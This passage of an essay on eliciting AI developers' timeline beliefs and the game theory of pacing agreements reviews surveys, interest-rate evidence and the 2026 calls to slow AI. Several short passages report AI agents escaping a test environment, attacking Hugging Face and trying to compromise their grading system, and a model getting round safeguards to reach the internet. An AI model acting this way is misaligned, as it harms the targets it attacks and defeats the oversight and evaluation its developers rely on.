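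Researchers should tell people that honesty pays and give the formula only to those who ask for it. Of the 60 students treated this way, one asked. Payment may not be necessary. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such rules with simply asking people online, and *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises their results as showing that the complicated rules do not always produce better data. Executives are unlikely to care about $8, and they may care a great deal about how a forecast would look if it leaked.

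### Questions that resolve late or never

Scoring rules can be applied to a forecast only once the outcome is known. That takes decades for a forecast about 2045, and the answer to "would our rival have paused if we had?" may never be known. Rewards are also a weak incentive for accurate forecasts about AGI, because a forecaster who expects AGI to kill everyone or make everyone rich has little use for a prize paid afterwards.

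Prelec (2004) proposed a way round this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a lab's staff say that the lab will automate its own research within five years, while the average prediction was that 20% would say so. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Each person's score also depends on how accurate their predictions were.

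The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes automation is close will expect that view to be more common than a sceptic would, and so will expect the group to underestimate it. Their honest answer is therefore the one most likely to prove more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large and its members start from the same background assumptions. A company's ten most senior managers are a small group and could easily agree on their answers beforehand. Few respondents will understand the logarithmic scoring either, so they have to take the researcher's word that honesty is their best strategy.

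Reciprocal scoring is simpler. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be accurate, the best way to predict them is to work out the truth. But everyone could also win by submitting the same guess without doing the work. Karger and colleagues argue that this temptation disappears if people know that at least one participant will do the work regardless, and if the prize is large enough.

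In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities due within a month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed on accuracy, a second on closeness to the forecasts of an expert panel (reciprocal scoring), and a third for a prize drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group scored directly on accuracy. The test had to use short-term questions so that the answers could be checked, and its results may not carry over to forecasts for 2045.

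The method's main flaw, which is serious for a technology race, is that forecasters are better off ignoring information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with information such as an untranslated article, but not with a training run that only one company's staff know about. Friends on opposite teams could also collude.

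Another approach is to ask forecasters about indicators, events whose outcomes will be known soon. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI within five years at 40%, and the indicator is whether an AI system will complete a software project lasting several weeks without help by next summer. If the forecaster's five-year estimate would rise to 60% after a yes and fall to 20% after a no, the question is well worth asking. If it would move only to 42% or 38%, the answer will be almost uninformative about the long-term forecast. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest judging how informative such questions are by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's judgments of them. Accurate forecasts of indicators do not prove that a forecaster is right about AGI, because the link between the two is itself a judgment.

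### Asking what someone would do

The most direct question to ask a rival is "If we paused, would you?" The answer can help distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, as with Demis Hassabis's reply about a pause. But a rival who intends to race also has a good reason to say yes.

Asking a lab to forecast its rival's choice raises a subtler problem, which Karger and colleagues illustrate with masks. A forecaster who is convinced that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments impose mandates in bad outbreaks.

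The same thing happens in a race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that clear evidence of danger will appear this year. If it does, each of two labs has an 80% chance of pausing. Otherwise each has a 10% chance, and neither lab reacts to the other. Overall, the rival has a 24% chance of pausing. An honest forecaster would put that chance at 57% given that Lab A pauses, because A's pause would be a sign that the evidence had appeared, and at 14% given that A does not. Lab A might conclude that its own pause would make the rival four times as likely to stop, when it would have no effect at all. If A needs to be 50% confident that the rival will pause before it holds back, this mistake would lead it to pause when it otherwise would not.

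Karger and colleagues recommend asking about immediate action with everything else held fixed. A company could be asked, "Suppose your company announced a six-month pause tomorrow, and nothing else had changed. What is the chance that your rival would pause within a month?" In the laboratory, an experimenter can go further by asking a player to choose a response to each possible move by the other player, then carrying out the response that applies. Two companies could do something similar by giving a neutral party sealed commitments that take effect only if both promise to pause.

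Executives may answer more freely about invented cases. In a vignette study, each respondent reads a short scenario with one detail varied at random, such as whether experts expect AGI in three years or twenty. A conjoint study varies several details at once and asks people to choose between two options, such as draft agreements with different lengths, partners and inspection rules. If respondents choose agreements that expose cheating within a month 62% of the time, and those that take a year 48% of the time, faster detection adds 14 percentage points to an agreement's support. Because the details vary independently, one study can compare the effects of the arrival date and the response window.

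In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared such surveys with referendums in which Swiss towns voted on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. The surveys broadly reproduced the effect of each applicant's characteristics on the real votes, and the paired conjoint design came closest. This result may not carry over to executives in a technology race, because the Swiss voters judged strangers on paper, much as survey respondents do, while an executive also has to consider investors, staff and a rival.

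Role-play restores some of that pressure. Before every move, the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* could have asked players when they expected the decisive technology to arrive and what they thought the other side would do. The records might then have shown why late agreements failed, though the players would still have been answering in role.

### Reading beliefs from markets and spending

Researchers may be able to infer what people expect from prices, without asking them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this idea to interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have little reason to save now. Lenders then demand a higher return, so long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise.

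In a standard formula, the real interest rate is about ρ + *x* + γ*g*, where ρ is the pure preference for the present, *x* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the growth rate of consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

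One objection is that people may still want to save even if they expect to be richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings cures and other goods that money cannot buy today, a dollar might be worth more later, and people would want to save to buy them.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the time of 30 releases of major AI models. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which predictions on a public forecasting site shifted towards earlier general AI. This does not fit the simple theory either, because the theory predicts that such news raises yields.

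Andrews and Farboodi show that several sets of beliefs could explain the fall in yields. In their basic model, an average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. AI may instead be enriching people who save a lot, and their savings would push yields down even if everyone expected faster growth. AI may also make the government's finances look safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours this last explanation and finds that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 events. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), argues that prices cannot distinguish "doom" from "bliss", since financial assets become irrelevant in both. Interest rates also reflect the beliefs of bondholders, who do not decide whether a lab races.

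Spending gives some evidence of what decision-makers expect. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as an informed bet by people with something to lose, but the same investment can follow from very different beliefs. Suppose a data centre costs 10. A firm that sees a 40% chance of early AGI and expects to gain 40 from being ready would build it, because 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is more than the cost. A firm that sees only a 10% chance would also build it if it expected to lose 150 by being left behind, because 0.1 × 150 = 15. An outsider who saw only that the two firms had spent the same amount could not tell which one thought early AGI was more likely.

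### A short questionnaire for a developer

No single method measures all four kinds of horizon, so an interviewer should ask about each one separately. The next table shows how, with answers from an imaginary executive.

| Question | What it measures | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Your company can have a certain profit of $100 million in one year, or a larger certain profit in six years. What is the smallest larger sum you would accept? | Patience | $129 million |
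| Leaving aside the arrival of AGI, what is the chance that you and your main rival will both still be developing leading models in two years? | Continuation of the rivalry | 90% |
| What is the chance that, within two years, some developer will have an AI that can do the work of its entire research staff? Within five years? Within ten? | Expected arrival time | 25%, 60%, 80% |
| If your rival secretly broke an agreement to slow down, how many months would you need to find out? How many more to return to full speed? | Response window | 4 and 2 |
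| How would the head of the rival company answer the third question? | Beliefs about the rival | 50% within two years |
| Suppose your rival paused tomorrow, inspectors confirmed it, and nothing else had changed. Would you pause? And if it had not paused? | The kind of game | Yes; no |

The patience question uses two future dates to exclude present bias and two certain profits to exclude risk. The interviewer should also say that the company cannot borrow against the later sum. The third question describes an ability instead of using the word "AGI", and the answers for its three dates show whether the executive thinks arrival becomes more or less likely over time.

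The answers can be combined into a yearly discount factor. Accepting $129 million in five years instead of $100 million now implies a factor of (100/129)^(1/5) = 0.95, or a discount rate of about 5%. A 25% chance of arrival within two years leaves a 75% chance of no arrival, or √0.75 = 0.87 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.82. Including the 90% chance that both companies survive those two years, or 0.95 a year, lowers the result to 0.78.

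The discount factor over the response window is the one that matters for cheating. The next table uses the same 5% rate and leaves out the chance that a company fails.

| Chance of arrival within two years | Factor over one year | Factor over a six-month response | Factor over a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.475 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

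Under the payoffs in the first table, cooperation requires a factor of at least 0.5. An executive who sees a 75% chance of arrival could therefore cooperate if the company could respond to cheating within six months. If the response took two years, even an executive who sees a 50% chance could not. Errors in measuring patience matter less than errors about the arrival date. If the executive's true discount rate were 30%, like that of Andreoni and Sprenger's students, the yearly factor in the top row would fall from 0.82 to 0.67, the same drop that would result from raising the chance of arrival from 25% to 50%.

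If arrival awards a prize instead of just ending the payoffs, the interviewer also needs to ask what winning and losing would be worth, and to use a condition like the one in the RAND model. In the example for that model, a 75% chance of arrival within two years is exactly the threshold between cooperation and betrayal when countries can react once a year.

The last two answers matter as much as the discount factor. The executive would pause if the rival did, which fits a stag hunt. But the executive also thinks the rival expects AGI sooner. If the rival's head also said 25%, both companies would benefit from hearing each other's answers.

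### Secrets, bluffs and the person who answers

Executives have reasons not to answer honestly. One who is raising money may exaggerate how close the technology is, one who fears regulation may play it down, and one who wants a rival to slow down may promise to slow down too. Companies may also refuse to answer. Sarma and colleagues expect labs to be reluctant to share measures of how far AI is automating their own research, partly because of competition and partly because of how regulators might react. Labs would have similar reasons to withhold how long they need to detect cheating, since a rival would then know how long it could cheat before being caught.

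Randomised response can protect individual employees who are asked a sensitive question, such as "Would your team skip a safety test to beat a rival's launch?" Each employee tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, but the researcher can still estimate the true share. If 65% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. The method cannot protect the company, which may want to hide that share.

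An employee's view may also differ from the firm's. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Averaging their answers can mislead. If nine managers put the chance that the technology arrives within two years at 20% and the chief executive puts it at 75%, the average is about 26%, but the company may act on 75%.

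Each question is best put to the person whose judgment the company uses. The finance chief knows what return the company demands, the head of research knows its internal forecasts, and the head of security knows how quickly it could spot a rival's secret project. The interviewer can ask each of them what the company would do if its rival paused, and what they would do themselves. Employees who fear looking disloyal may find the question about the company easier to answer, and a wide gap between the two answers suggests that a change of leadership could change the company's choice.

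## What do AI developers expect, and how does it bear on their choices?

Researchers have often asked AI experts when the technology will arrive, which is one of the questions in that questionnaire. The answers depend on whom they ask and how they word the question. Several heads of leading companies have given much earlier dates than most outside experts, and in 2026 they called for rivals to slow down together. This fits poorly with the common belief, which implies that the people with the shortest timelines should be the most eager to race.

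### Surveys of experts

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in which year. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

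The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive and, assuming it does, 2050 as the year. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the year. Without the assumption that AGI arrives, an expert who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065.

The panel seems to have underestimated short-term progress. When the survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an example of level 8.

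Forecasts in an older survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. People also tend to give later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at which the probability reaches 50%. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey, so a single year's median is a weak basis for planning.

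*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities. Many researchers consider the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk, but they disagree about when it will happen and whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI faster than before.

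Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so past accuracy does not show which group is right.

### Dates from the companies

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI systems resembling a new country of highly intelligent people might exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Company heads disagree. According to *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, Amodei has said such a system could be running by the end of 2026, while Hassabis has said AGI might take another decade. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AGI already "kind of went whooshing by." Less than two years earlier, all three had expected AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published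 an update in November 2026 that again put the intelligence explosion in 2027, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

These dates can go into the grim-trigger condition, as the imaginary executive's did. Suppose "almost certainly" means a 95% chance by the end of 2030, and the company discounts the future at 5% a year. At the end of 2026, its effective yearly discount factor is about 0.45, which is too low for cooperation under the first payoff table if rivals take a year to respond to cheating. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the factor is 0.53 and cooperation is barely possible. The panel's median expert, who puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20%, has a factor of 0.93.

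Outside experts should therefore find cooperation easy, and a company with Anthropic's forecast should be close to abandoning it. But in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was the most prominent advocate of slowing down.

### From Davos to an open appeal

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably back a pause if all his rivals paused. Amodei replied, "I would prefer that" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh), and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The two men disagree by years about when AGI will arrive but gave the same answer, so their answer did not come from expecting AGI soon.

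In July, OpenAI lost control of its models during a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and slowed other development.

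On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not promise to use those tools.

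The site lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 people in a copy of the list from the first day. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and a quarter signed anonymously. The list is not a poll, because it leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign.

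The signatories also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

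John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason that a game theorist would recognise. He signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge of this kind makes it easier for labs in a stag hunt to hold back. Researchers at rival companies have added to this by publishing together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark are both authors of a September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

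The appeals grew more urgent that month. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as Axios reported, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

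He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, supported the call the same day. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, and that the benefits of pacing would far outweigh the drawbacks.

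### What the companies did

The table sorts the main steps by whether they needed a rival's agreement.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Needed others to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Carried out in September | No |
| Anthropic admits embedded outside evaluators | Begun | No |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next flagship model | Under way until at least January | No |
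| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Adopted as an experiment | No |
| A law imposes a similar wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
| Companies must show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes |
| The United States and China limit how fast AI may improve itself | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |

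The companies took only steps that they could take alone. Strictly, this is not yet cooperation, because no rival had agreed to do the same. But these steps contradict the claim that nobody can slow down alone, at least for delays of a few weeks. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI stressed that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz says OpenAI paused because an internal model had got round security safeguards to reach the internet.

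Separate decisions of this kind can look like an agreement from outside. By August, before most of these steps, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the race already resembled a motor race under a caution flag, although there was no formal deal.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is postponing pre-training by at least six weeks, from November. Dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

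These steps are small by the standard he set in September, when he argued that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and the legal wait described in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* by a third to a half.

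OpenAI has supported limits on AI more in principle than in practice. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Pachocki admitted that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Rivals therefore could not easily use it to check on each other.

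### What stands in the way

China is an obstacle to most plans for pacing. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. His September essay ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on self-improving AI; and a general slowdown or pause. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it with Cold War limits on missile numbers. That comparison holds only if a small lead is not decisive. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that coordination on this scale was highly unrealistic in the current state of the world.

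President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and his administration has favoured light regulation so that American companies stay ahead of China. But it was open to some of the underlying measures. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the administration had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline does not slow development, but it could help each side learn sooner of trouble on the other.

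American antitrust law discourages the companies from promising each other to slow down. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their purpose, and Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could be one of these, as a restriction on output. If it were, a safety argument would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. So the law makes it risky to exchange the explicit promises that would help players in a stag hunt trust each other. A statute that bound every company would remove the need for promises, and Amodei now asks for such a law. Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

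Critics also suspect the leading companies of writing rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs from one country would decide how fast AI should advance, protected by an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning industry control of regulators, in 2025. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, regulatory capture by AI labs was among the top concerns. According to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

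### A near danger and a distant prize

The appeals of 2026 do not clearly refute the idea that short timelines lead to racing, because Amodei brought forward the date of a danger and expected the main benefits later. In the same essay, he gave AI 5 to 10 years to cure most major diseases. Someone who expects trouble next year and the main benefits in several years can slow down without giving up much. A leader who expected a decisive military advantage next year would be in a different position, even with the same estimate of when AGI would exist.

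Suppose every company could wait a year, a disaster would forfeit the prize, and going ahead now carries a 20% risk of disaster. At an annual discount rate of 5%, waiting is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 16%. At 30%, waiting is never worthwhile, because even a certain prize next year is worth only 77% of its full value today, less than the 80% expected from going ahead now. So a patient company should be more willing to accept a shared delay, as long as its rivals also wait.

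Amodei also gave a reason for cooperating late that the models discussed so far leave out. He thought pausing in 2023 made little sense because the AI models of the time could not act coherently in the world and could barely deceive anyone. He thought trying to fix their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's AI models about what can go wrong. If he is right, a pause is more useful close to the danger than long before it. Bostrom gave a similar reason for pausing only after AGI exists.

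None of this shows that the shorter timeline caused the appeals, because too much changed at once between January and September: AI progress sped up, agents attacked a real company, more than a thousand employees signed a statement, and a researcher resigned in public. Hassabis and Amodei had also given their Davos answers before these events. They apparently already preferred mutual restraint when the danger seemed further off, so events may have changed only how urgent the danger seemed and how likely rivals were to agree.

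Their preference also has limits. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not get there first, would not apply if everybody paused, as the Davos question assumed. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply. He may have changed his mind, or he may want a slower race but not a halt.

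### Fear, cheap talk or self-interest

One explanation for the appeals is that the companies' leaders fear disaster more than they value winning. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own work with no assurance that rivals would do the same. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But the delays lasted weeks, which is too short to show how much the companies fear the end of the world. A firm worried only about lawsuits, stolen models and embarrassed customers might have done the same after a summer of security failures. Opinions also differ within the companies. Lotz notes that some Anthropic employees now think people will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, a view that Amodei rejects.

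Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, pushing its competitors to copy those practices. He admits that this works better for the leader, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore races to superintelligence to improve safety, and draws others into both races. He thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

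The appeals might also be cheap talk, meaning statements the speaker can make without giving anything up. That would fit the Davos answers, much of the July statement, and the support Altman and Musk gave on the day of the essay, which bound neither of them. A lab that intends to race would make the same appeal, since it gains if a rival believes it and slows down. Cheap talk doesn't explain the later delays well, though, because the labs lost money and time. The appeals may also have hurt the companies' business. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported ahead of the companies' planned share offerings that the pledges had unsettled some buyers.

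Self-interest is harder to rule out because it can explain support for a slowdown from almost anyone in the race. A leader benefits from rules that preserve its lead, and a laggard benefits if the leaders slow down while it catches up. Slower progress could also save money. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that investors would see a clearer path to profit if companies spent less on the race. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, for example, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use.

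Anthropic's conduct on legislation is mixed evidence of whether it wants soft rules. Amodei says that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from being sued. A firm seeking soft rules would be unlikely to ask for either. But in October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it, partly over whether federal rules would override state rules.

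Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors expected the delay to affect the company. The shares, listed on 19 November, rose 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. This might suggest that investors expected the delay to cost little or even to help. But a broker recommended the shares on the same day, and they joined a major index, either of which could explain a rise.

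Cheap talk alone therefore looks like the weakest explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic did from September on, though it may describe other supporters. Fear and self-interest could both have played a part, since a frightened company can still prefer the rules that suit it.

### What would tell them apart

Better evidence would come from situations in which the three motives lead to different conduct.

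| Situation | Fear of disaster | Cheap talk | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January comes and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished | It extends the delay | It starts training anyway | It extends the delay only if rivals are well behind |
| A rival pauses and inspectors confirm it | The company pauses too | It carries on | It pauses if it is ahead and catches up if it is behind |
| A bill would restrict the largest developers and exempt small ones | It supports the bill | It praises the bill and does nothing for it | It lobbies to include smaller rivals |
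| The company falls from first place to third | It still wants limits on everyone, itself included | It drops the subject | It wants limits that affect mainly the leaders |

The first of these tests comes in January. It would be informative only if Anthropic published beforehand the standard that its safety work must meet. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether the company was satisfied with that work or just impatient. Its embedded evaluators could also report how much staff and computing power actually moved from capability work to safety. For the bill, lobbying records and leaked drafts would be more useful than essays. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he has left regulators to decide where that line falls, so nobody can yet check which companies his proposal would burden.

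A survey could separate the effect of when developers expect advanced AI from the effect of how dangerous they think it is. Researchers could ask employees at several labs when they expect AI to automate its own research, how likely they think a disaster is, and whether they would support a binding limit on their own company if rivals accepted it too. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects much of this from its panel, and asked about catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If people who agree about the risk support limits more when they expect the technology sooner, then expecting it soon encourages cooperation apart from any effect of the risk. If their support depends only on the risk, the appeals of 2026 are evidence about fear but not much evidence about time horizons.
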